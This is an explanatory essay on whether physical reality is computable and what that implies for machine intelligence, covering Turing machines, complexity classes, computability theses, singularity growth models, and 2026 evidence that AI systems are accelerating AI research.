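# Is reality fully computable, and what would that mean for the limits of machine intelligence?

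## What it means for reality to be computable

A process is computable if a computer following fixed rules can work out what the process does, to any required accuracy, given enough time and memory. Whether the whole physical world is computable in this sense is an open question that involves physics, mathematical logic and the philosophy of mind. Logicians worked out the mathematics of computability in the 1930s, and in the 1980s the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram used it to make a claim about nature.

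The question matters for artificial intelligence because many arguments that machines could match and then far surpass human minds start from physics. The reasoning is that a brain is a physical system, and a computer can reproduce whatever a physical system does. Some critics reply that mathematical insight, life or consciousness lies outside any computation. Others accept that much of the world is computable but point to parts that are not, or that would take too much computing power. People on all sides use "computable" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

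### Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether that formula is provable. To show this, he first needed an exact account of what a mechanical method is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the informal requirements. The method has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, needing no insight or ingenuity. In Turing's day a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and the machine he defined is a simplified model of that person at work.

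A Turing machine has a tape of squares, as long as it needs, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a finite table sets what it does next, based on its state and the symbol under the head. For example, if the machine is in state 4 and reads a 1, it might write a 0, move one square to the left and go to state 7. Other lines of the table make the machine stop. A machine this simple can add numbers, forecast the weather and run a neural network, though the tables for such tasks are long and a real Turing machine would be extremely slow.

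Turing also showed that one machine can compute anything the others can. If we write any machine's table on the tape of this universal machine, followed by that machine's input, the universal machine will work through the table and produce the same output. A laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is finite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out.

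### What no program can do

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Running the program and waiting does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop later. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Anyone who knew whether this program ever stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true.

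No program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H did. Given the text of any program and any input, H would always finish and correctly output either "halts" or "runs for ever". We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops only if H said it would run for ever, and loops only if H output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

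The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but programmers still settle particular cases every day. It also covers only Turing machines, not every machine one might imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an accelerating Turing machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It writes a 0 on an answer square, simulates some other program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if that program halts. After two moments, the square holds the right answer. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the idea is not contradictory. A hypercomputer is any system, real or imagined, that computes something no Turing machine can, and we can only find out through physics whether nature contains one.

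A counting argument shows that uncomputable functions also far outnumber computable ones. Consider functions that assign 0 or 1 to each positive whole number. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can put the programs that compute such functions in a numbered list, shortest first. Call their functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function g by g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). It differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so g is not on the list and no program computes it. Adding g to the list would leave out another function, which the same construction would produce. Since programs can be listed in full and these functions cannot, the functions form a larger infinity.

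A real number is computable if a program can print its digits one after another indefinitely. π is computable, but as with functions, almost all real numbers are not. This is less of a limitation than it sounds, because almost all uncomputable numbers and functions have no finite description, so nobody could ask for a particular one. The halting function is an exception, because it can be defined in a sentence and its values would be useful.

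### Problems that take too long

A computable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. A polynomial-time method needs at most a number of steps proportional to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, while the steps in an exponential-time method grow like 2ⁿ. Suppose a computer takes a billion steps a second and n is 100. A method that needs n² steps finishes in ten microseconds, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years, some 3,000 times the age of the universe.

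P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to fill in but seconds to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but there are far too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Fortnow adds that tens of thousands of such problems, called NP-complete, are equivalent, meaning that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for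 all.

Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Most computer scientists think the two differ, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. AI systems have not settled the question, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. It compares two formulas for combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but the permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this leaves P versus NP open because ordinary programs can do things other than add and multiply, and may be much more powerful as a result. He does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Scott Aaronson,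 responding to the same week of results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), wrote instead that a proof "is not far".

Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for a list of variables that make a logical formula true. The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that its hardest cases need exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Cook (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, so it is no longer safe to assume that NP-complete problems take exponential time. The new method has no practical use, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

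"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how an algorithm's running time grows in the worst case, so either label can mislead about how hard a problem is in practice. Computational Complexity notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still do well on the cases people care about.

Quantum computers have their own complexity class, BQP, which contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as one likes. BQP includes everything in P, as well as the factoring of large numbers, for which nobody has published a polynomial-time method on an ordinary computer. It probably does not include the NP-complete problems, since a quantum computer cannot try all solutions at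 once and read off the right one. Quantum speed-ups seem to depend on special structure in the problem. In November 2026, an AI proved a conjecture that supports this, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the result rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits.

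None of this enlarges the set of computable functions. A Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, though every known general method for doing so takes exponentially long.

### Claims that go by similar names

Copeland and Shagrir complain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that the phrase "Church–Turing thesis" is now used for many claims that are very different from the original. The original thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a human clerk can calculate by rote, given unlimited paper and patience. The evidence for it is strong. The American logician Alonzo Church independently developed a very different definition of calculability from Turing's, yet it covered exactly the same functions. So did every later attempt, and nobody has found a counterexample. Turing still did not think that anyone could prove the thesis, and he described the status of a closely related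 one as "something between a theorem and a definition".

But agreement about what clerks can do is no evidence about what neurons or waterfalls do. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the arguments Church and Turing gave lend this no support. Searle's conclusion may well be true, but deriving it requires a premise about physics that the 1936 thesis does not contain.

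The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. As in weather forecasting, simulating a system means computing an approximate description of how it develops. The thesis combines two proposals from 1985. Wolfram suggested that universal computers can simulate any physical system. Deutsch required the simulation to be perfect. He saw that a Turing machine, which moves in discrete steps, cannot perfectly match a system that changes continuously, so he proposed a universal quantum computer instead. The thesis is an empirical claim, so its truth depends on the laws of nature. Robin Gandy proved a related result for a restricted class of discrete machines, but the general question remains open.

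The Total thesis makthe stronger claim that a Turing machine can answer every question about a physical system's behaviour. This is false if a universal Turing machine, with its endless tape, counts as a physical system. Such a machine's table has finitely many lines, so another computer can simulate it exactly for any number of steps. But whether the machine will ever stop on a given input depends on its whole infinite future, and a program that answered every such question correctly would solve the halting problem. So a system can be perfectly simulable while questions about it are undecidable, meaning that no program answers all of them correctly.

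This example depends on the tape being endless. A machine with N bits of memory, including the state of its processor, has at most 2ᴺ configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. In principle, one can therefore always find out whether a real computer, left to itself, will stop. For one gigabyte of memory, though, this could take about 2 to the power of eight billion steps, which is far too many to run in practice.

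An undecidable question in physics would block a simulation of the universe only if the step from one physical state to the next depended on the answer, and nature would then contain a hypercomputer. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes this point against one argument that undecidable questions prove the universe can't be simulated. No one has found evidence of such a hypercomputer. People who argue from undecidability in this way have usually missed the difference between the Deutsch–Wolfram and Total theses.

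The extended Church–Turing thesis adds a claim about efficiency. In the version the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave in 2003, if any hardware device computes a function in T(n) steps, a Turing machine can do it in T(n)ᵏ steps for some fixed k. This holds well for familiar designs. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) reports that a computation taking T(n) steps on a random-access machine, which is close to an ordinary computer, takes at most about T(n)³ steps on a Turing machine with several tapes. This is why one can speak of P without mentioning a particular machine. Quantum computers are the obvious challenge to the extended thesis, which is false if BQP is larger than P. The factoring example suggests that BQP is larger, and *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) reports that most people in the field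 conjecture the same. The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis would still hold, because it sets no time limit.

### Is the universe itself a computer?

Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built the first working general-purpose, program-controlled computer in 1941, suggested in *Rechnender Raum* ("Space Computes", 1969) that the universe is a computer. He had in mind a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each take one of a few states and update in discrete steps according to the states of their neighbours.

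The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell is on or off, and four rules determine its next state. For example, a cell that is on turns off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, describe large patterns that hold together, move and reproduce. Some patterns of hundreds of thousands of cells behave as universal Turing machines, which can run the Game of Life inside itself. Zuse hoped that with the right rules such patterns would behave like real particles. Deutsch and the physicist Seth Lloyd have suggested replacing the classical grid with a quantum computer.

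A computer can simulate a storm without the storm being a computer, so the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis could be true even if Zuse's is false. It is also unclear what it means for a natural object to compute. Engineers decide in advance which voltages in a laptop stand for which symbols, but nobody has done that for a river or a galaxy. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that many systems count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how we translate their physical states into logical ones.

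Defenders of Zuse still have to show that all known physics could emerge from one simple computation, and to find evidence that it does. Copeland and colleagues also raise the implementation problem, the objection that something has to run the computation. Conway first played the Game of Life with plastic counters on a Go board. The counters could not themselves be patterns in the game, because there would be no game without them. Likewise, if electrons, atoms and everything else in physics are patterns in the universe's computation, none of them can be the hardware that runs it.

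The hardware could be something unknown to physics, such as a computer in another universe, but then the only reason to believe in it is that the theory requires it. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests that mathematical objects are the hardware, but these exist outside time, if they exist at all, and a computation is a process in which one step leads to the next. John Wheeler, another physicist, thought that observers bring the underlying yes-or-no facts into being. But observers are parts of the universe, so they would have to be both the hardware and one of the patterns running on it. The remaining options are to treat the theory as a useful fiction, which means no longer claiming that it is true, or to admit that nobody can know what the hardware is.

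Copeland and colleagues believe that Zuse's thesis is false, but they do not offer these arguments as a refutation. If a physicist found a simple automaton that reproduced all of particle physics, most people would take it very seriously and leave the hardware question for later. So far no one has found one. Arguments about machine intelligence do not depend on Zuse's thesis, because they require that a computer can simulate the brain, not that the brain or the universe around it is a computer.

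### Randomness and continuous quantities

Nature may contain two things that Turing machines lack. The first is chance. According to the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom will decay. If someone watched a radioactive sample forever, writing a 1 for each second in which some atom decayed and a 0 for every other second, the resulting string would be uncomputable with probability one, by the counting argument. That does not make the sample a hypercomputer, because nobody can use it to answer a question of their choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, echoing Turing, says that a machine with a random element can do more than a Turing machine, but "doing more is not the same as computing more". A computer can also calculate the probabilities and then draw its own random numbers, which gives a possible history of the sample instead of the actual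 one. For most purposes, including the simulation of a brain, a possible history seems good enough.

The second is continuity. Most physical theories let positions, speeds and times take any real value, and almost all real values are uncomputable. In principle, a single real number could encode the whole halting function, with its nth digit a 1 if the nth program halts. Anyone able to measure such a quantity to unlimited precision could read off the answers. There is no evidence that anyone can prepare or measure a quantity that precisely, and real instruments are accurate to only a modest number of digits. Continuity does rule out an exact copy, which is why the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis includes the words "to any specified accuracy".

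| Claim | If some events are truly random | If quantities are truly continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | No effect: rote calculation leaves nothing to chance | No effect: clerks write separate symbols |
| Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | False if a simulation must match the actual outcomes; may hold if the right probabilities are enough | Rules out perfect simulation; approximation may still work if the laws let a computer keep errors small |
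| Total thesis | False if "when will this atom decay?" counts as a question about behaviour | Exact questions, such as whether a quantity is precisely zero, can become undecidable |
| Extended thesis | Harmless in versions that give the Turing machine a supply of random numbers | False if a device could store and use exact real numbers, which no known device can |
| Zuse's thesis | A deterministic grid needs hidden rules behind the apparent chance | Rules out a classical grid; a quantum computer can accommodate some continuous quantities |

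### From physics to unlimited intelligence

The full argument from a computable world to limitless machine intelligence has four steps.

- (A) A computer can simulate every physical process.
- (B) So a computer can simulate a brain.
- (C) The simulation has the brain's abilities, and perhaps its consciousness.
- (D) More computation then gives more intelligence, without limit.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the argument but fairly describes its first half. The brain is a finite physical system that develops according to physical laws. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate that development, so simulating a brain is possible in principle.

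Step A is the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, and one physical process that no Turing machine could approximate would refute it. B might still be true, because an uncomputable process near a black hole, say, would not affect B unless brains used that process. Even if A is true, B may be of little practical use, since a simulation that is possible "in principle" could take longer than the age of the universe. An ordinary computer might be that slow if brains relied on large-scale quantum computation. Someone would also have to measure a brain in enough detail to start the simulation, and no thesis about computability guarantees that this is possible.

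C raises a different question, which is whether a simulation has the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated calculator gives real answers, although a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Proving theorems and planning are more like calculating, so if B holds, it is hard to see how a good enough simulation could lack those abilities. It is more doubtful that a simulation would be conscious. Searle accepted that a computer can simulate a brain but denied that this would be enough to give the simulation a mind, and the two positions are consistent.

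D does not follow from the other three. A machine with all of a brain's abilities still cannot solve the halting problem, and extra speed helps far more with some tasks than with others. If a task takes n² steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem about thirty times larger in the same time. If the task requires searching through 2ⁿ possibilities, the same computer can handle only about ten more variables. The classes P and NP cannot settle how much of intelligence resembles each kind of task, because they describe worst cases and exact answers, and a clever approximation is often enough.

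Machine intelligence also does not have to depend on A and B. The AI systems that proved VP ≠ VNP and refuted the exponential time hypothesis do not simulate brains. A proof that brains are uncomputable would rule out building machine intelligence by simulating them, but it would not settle how far engineers' current methods can go.

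## Singularity arguments and what they assume about computation

Step D in the argument above goes from machines with human abilities to machine intelligence without limit. Defenders of this step mostly rely on feedback. Designing computers takes intelligence, so a machine that is good enough at it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence through this feedback. A singularity is the point at which such growth becomes extreme, and in the strict mathematical sense it means infinite growth in finite time. An explosion needs much weaker premises than a strict singularity, though writers often conflate the two.

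### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
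3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs a further assumption, because each machine can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. If the first machine designs one that is 1% better, the second designs one that is 0.5% better, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 2% better than the first, however long the series continues.

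The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" to mean human-level machine intelligence, "AI+" to mean anything above the human level, and "AI++" to mean intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He defends each premise separately and qualifies each with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way.

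One of Chalmers's arguments that there will be AI relies on brain emulation. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. This is a modest version of steps A to C, because it covers only brains and only their behaviour, and leaves consciousness aside. He also argues that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, people working deliberately should be able to produce it too. This second argument does not require simulating a brain.

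Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ assumes that people will create AI by a method they can extend. Machine learning is a good example, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation fits this premise badly, because a more accurate copy of a human brain is still only as intelligent as a human. Emulation therefore gives only weak support for AI+, unless running the copy faster is enough, even though it gives the strongest support for AI.

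The last premise, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) states it as the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AIs. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th successor is about eleven times as intelligent as the first machine, and the 73rd about a thousand times. The thesis closes the gap in Good's argument, but it is also the hardest premise to defend. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. Yampolskiy replies that a system better than people at everything must also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much better the next system will be. Yampolskiy concedes that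 this objection is probably Walsh's strongest.

Chalmers makes his argument without defining intelligence. As the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Chalmers needs only some cognitive capacities that can grow explosively and that correlate with intelligence. This gives the argument an extra way to fail, because machines might become superb at designing machines while improving much less at everything else.

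### Doublings that take half as long

Ray Solomonoff quantified the argument in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He supposed that a community of human-level AIs takes four years to double its own speed. Working twice as fast, it needs only two years for the next doubling, then one year, and so on. After eight years its speed is infinite, a moment Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

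Eliezer Yudkowsky's shorter version, which Hutter quotes and considers the most compelling argument for a singularity, starts with a doubling time of two years. The doublings then take

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

because after n doublings the time left until the end of the fourth year is 4/2ⁿ years, which shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. The growth is extremely lopsided. One month before the end, the machines are only about 48 times as fast as when they started.

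The arithmetic is sound, so any doubt has to be about the premises. The argument assumes that machines do all the research that leads to faster computers, and that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before. It also assumes that a machine twice as fast gets through twice as much of that thinking in a year, with nothing else holding it up, and that there is no limit to how fast a computer can be. Relaxing just one of these assumptions is enough to keep speed from becoming infinite. For example, if building each new generation of computers takes at least a month, however quickly the machines design it, the doubling time falls to a month and stays there. Speed still grows about 4,000-fold a year.

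The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by extending trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he drew on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and on estimates of the brain's computing power. Hutter reports that these estimates cluster around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, whether they come from counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, or comparing speech-recognition programs with the auditory cortex. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity at 2045. He also expected the rate of exponential growth to grow exponentially. This "double exponential" growth is extremely steep but finite on every date, so his singularity is not one in the strict sense.

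An extrapolation of this kind doesn't assume that machines improve themselves, but it does assume that the trend will continue and that the data are a fair sample. Hutter warns that Kurzweil's plots can depend on which data he selects. The economist Robin Hanson's figures for the world economy at least show that growth rates have jumped before. The economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. But two earlier jumps are not many, and they don't show that a third must come.

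### The growth equation

One equation covers most of these cases. Let I be machine intelligence, measured on some scale on which it makes sense to speak of doubling, and suppose that

dI/dt = kIᵖ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p measures the feedback, meaning how strongly the present level of intelligence affects the speed of further improvement. If I starts at 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

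I(t) = 1 / (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(1/(p − 1)).

When p is above 1, the quantity in the large brackets falls to zero at time 1/((p − 1)k), and I becomes infinite at that moment. When p is below 1, the bracket keeps growing and I rises like a power of time, for example like t² when p is ½. When p is exactly 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential eᵏᵗ. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. Taking k as ¼ per year gives these results:

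| p | Each doubling takes | I after 3 years | I after 10 years | I after 19 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 1.9 | 5.1 | 11 | never |
| 1 | as long as the last | 2.1 | 12 | 116 | never |
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 2.3 | 32 | 3.2 million | 20 years |
| 2 | half as long as the last | 4 | – | – | 4 years |

The row for p = 2 matches Yudkowsky's argument exactly. Chalmers's 10% gains give p = 1 if every generation takes equally long to design, and p = 2 if design time is inversely proportional to intelligence. The cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After three years, the values for p = 0.5, 1 and 1.2 are all between 1.9 and 2.3, although they lead to very different futures.

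Now add a ceiling M, the highest level that physics or the nature of the task allows:

dI/dt = kIᵖ(1 − I/M).

When I is small compared with M, the new factor is close to 1 and barely affects growth. As I approaches M, the factor falls to zero and growth stops, so I stays finite for any p. But with p = 2 and M a million times the starting level, I climbs from 1,000 to 500,000 in about a day and a half, passing 500,000 within half an hour of when the original equation gave infinity. With M = 10, I reaches 5 after about four years and then levels off. Showing that a ceiling exists therefore rules out a strict singularity, but ruling out an explosion requires showing that the ceiling is low. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably forbid infinite growth, but adds that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that the difference may not matter much to anyone living through it.

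### Faster or more intelligent?

Solomonoff's doublings are of speed, and faster machines are not automatically more intelligent. Hutter calls rapid growth in computing resources a "speed explosion" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a simulated world full of people. If the computers running it double in speed, the people and their surroundings speed up together, and the people notice only that the outside world seems slower. If the speed became infinite in finite time, they could live through an endless future without getting cleverer. People outside would see the activity accelerate until they could no longer follow it, and from then on they could not recognise any further gain in intelligence.

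Speed matters more if only the thinkers speed up, because they then have more time to think between events, which should lead to better decisions. But their observations arrive no faster, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. Walsh objects that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy answers that thousands of years of training might produce a dog that plays decent chess, though he admits that this is speculation. The dog is not a very good comparison, since the singularity arguments start from machines that can already do research. A scientist who could fit ten years of thought into one would get more done, except where the work involved waiting for experiments.

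Intelligence may also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, nobody can do better than perfect play, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by exhaustive search takes far too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. For the general case, Hutter uses a formal measure he developed with Shane Legg, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It scores every agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the top score. No Turing machine can compute what AIXI does, so real machines can approach the maximum but not reach it.

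A bounded score does not tell us much about whether machines could far surpass people, because that depends on where people are on the scale. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but cannot rule it out. He also shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Suppose perfect chess has intelligence 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t, for t below 1. On this scale progress is steady. If we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I) instead, their intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1, although they play exactly the same moves. The value of p also depends on the scale, so a claim that p is above 1 means little until someone says what I measures. For the feedback argument, the natural choice is a measure closely tied to how much research a machine can do in a year.

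### Which premises are about computability?

Few singularity arguments depend on reality being fully computable. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation assumes that the brain is at least approximately computable and that a simulation of it would have the brain's abilities. Hutter assumes for simplicity that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, but says that his arguments seldom need the assumption. Good's argument needs only the claim that some machine can outdo people at every intellectual activity, and engineers could build such a machine without simulating a brain. None of these writers supposes that a machine will solve the halting problem. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objects that Turing machines can't build machines of a higher computational class, but his objection applies only if an intelligence explosion requires hypercomputers.

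Other premises concern resources. Kurzweil assumes that hardware will keep getting cheaper, and Solomonoff assumes that it will improve without end and without manufacturing delays. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in his simulated society if the supply of computation is fixed, even if the algorithms improve. In the growth equation, resources mostly determine k and M.

The premises about returns to research determine p. They include Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Solomonoff's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. These premises could be false even if the universe is fully computable and has plenty of energy and silicon, and they could be true even if brains do something uncomputable. So a proof that physics is fully computable would do little to settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion.

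### Do ideas get too hard to find?

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the returns premises, mainly on the grounds that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest one. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. Hardware has doubled in power dozens of times, but few people would say that computers' intelligence has doubled as often. Since the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, he thinks its defenders need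 much better evidence than they have offered.

One purely mathematical reply, from Yampolskiy, is that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually passes every number. This is correct but helps very little, because such growth is too slow to call an explosion. The series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and over 270 million to pass 20.

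A better reply accepts that ideas get harder to find and asks whether machine researchers multiply quickly enough to compensate. Economists often describe the growth of a technology A by

dA/dt = cLᴸA¹⁻ᴴ,

where L is research effort, the exponent ᴸ (call it l) says how much extra effort helps, and the exponent ᴴ (call it h) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let machines do all the research, and suppose that doubling A doubles the research they can do. L is then proportional to A, and the equation turns into the growth equation with p = 1 + l − h. Ideas can get harder to find and p can still be above 1, provided l is larger than h.

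Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 Moore's law doublings while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Since the pace of progress stayed roughly constant, the extra effort must have offset the extra difficulty, which makes h about a fifth of l. That gives p ≈ 1 + 0.8l, which is above 1 for any positive l. So the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests, if anything, that fully automated chip research would accelerate.

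The calculation does not refute Thorstad, because it assumes that better chips bring proportionately more research and that nothing else is in short supply. If research ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, as scores on his examples tend to, then even a small h eventually makes growth slower than exponential. But once a machine can do a researcher's whole job, twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of it, so the amount of research need not follow the logarithm. Teams do get less efficient as they grow, but l already accounts for that. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because experiments, chip factories and data centres take time and money however many machine researchers there are. A shortage of any of them could keep p below 1 while it lasted.

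### What AI research looked like in 2026

By 2026 some of this had become a question for measurement. If k stays the same, and the percentage growth rate of I goes from g₁ to g₂ while I itself rises from I₁ to I₂, the growth equation gives

p = 1 + ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(I₂/I₁).

A growth rate that rises as machines improve points to a p above 1, and a constant rate points to a p of exactly 1. But this assumes k is constant, and k changes because companies keep hiring people and buying chips.

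OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides the most direct evidence that machines have begun to do AI research. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In a September report with the same title, OpenAI said that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of human labour. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

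These figures bear on Good's premise that a machine could design machines, which is now partly true. They are almost no help in estimating p, because a success rate doesn't measure how fast research progresses. Even if 46% of all research work now took no time, research would go less than twice as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 54%. Thomas Kwa has similarly argued that if coding is half of a researcher's job and the other half is a strict bottleneck, speeding up coding can at most double the output. OpenAI also expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

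In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Algorithmic progress matters for Thorstad's bottlenecks because a company can apply a new algorithm across its models without building a factory, so the feedback can run faster than chip-making would allow. But past progress does not show that the next algorithm is as easy to find as the last. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

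Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR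 discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

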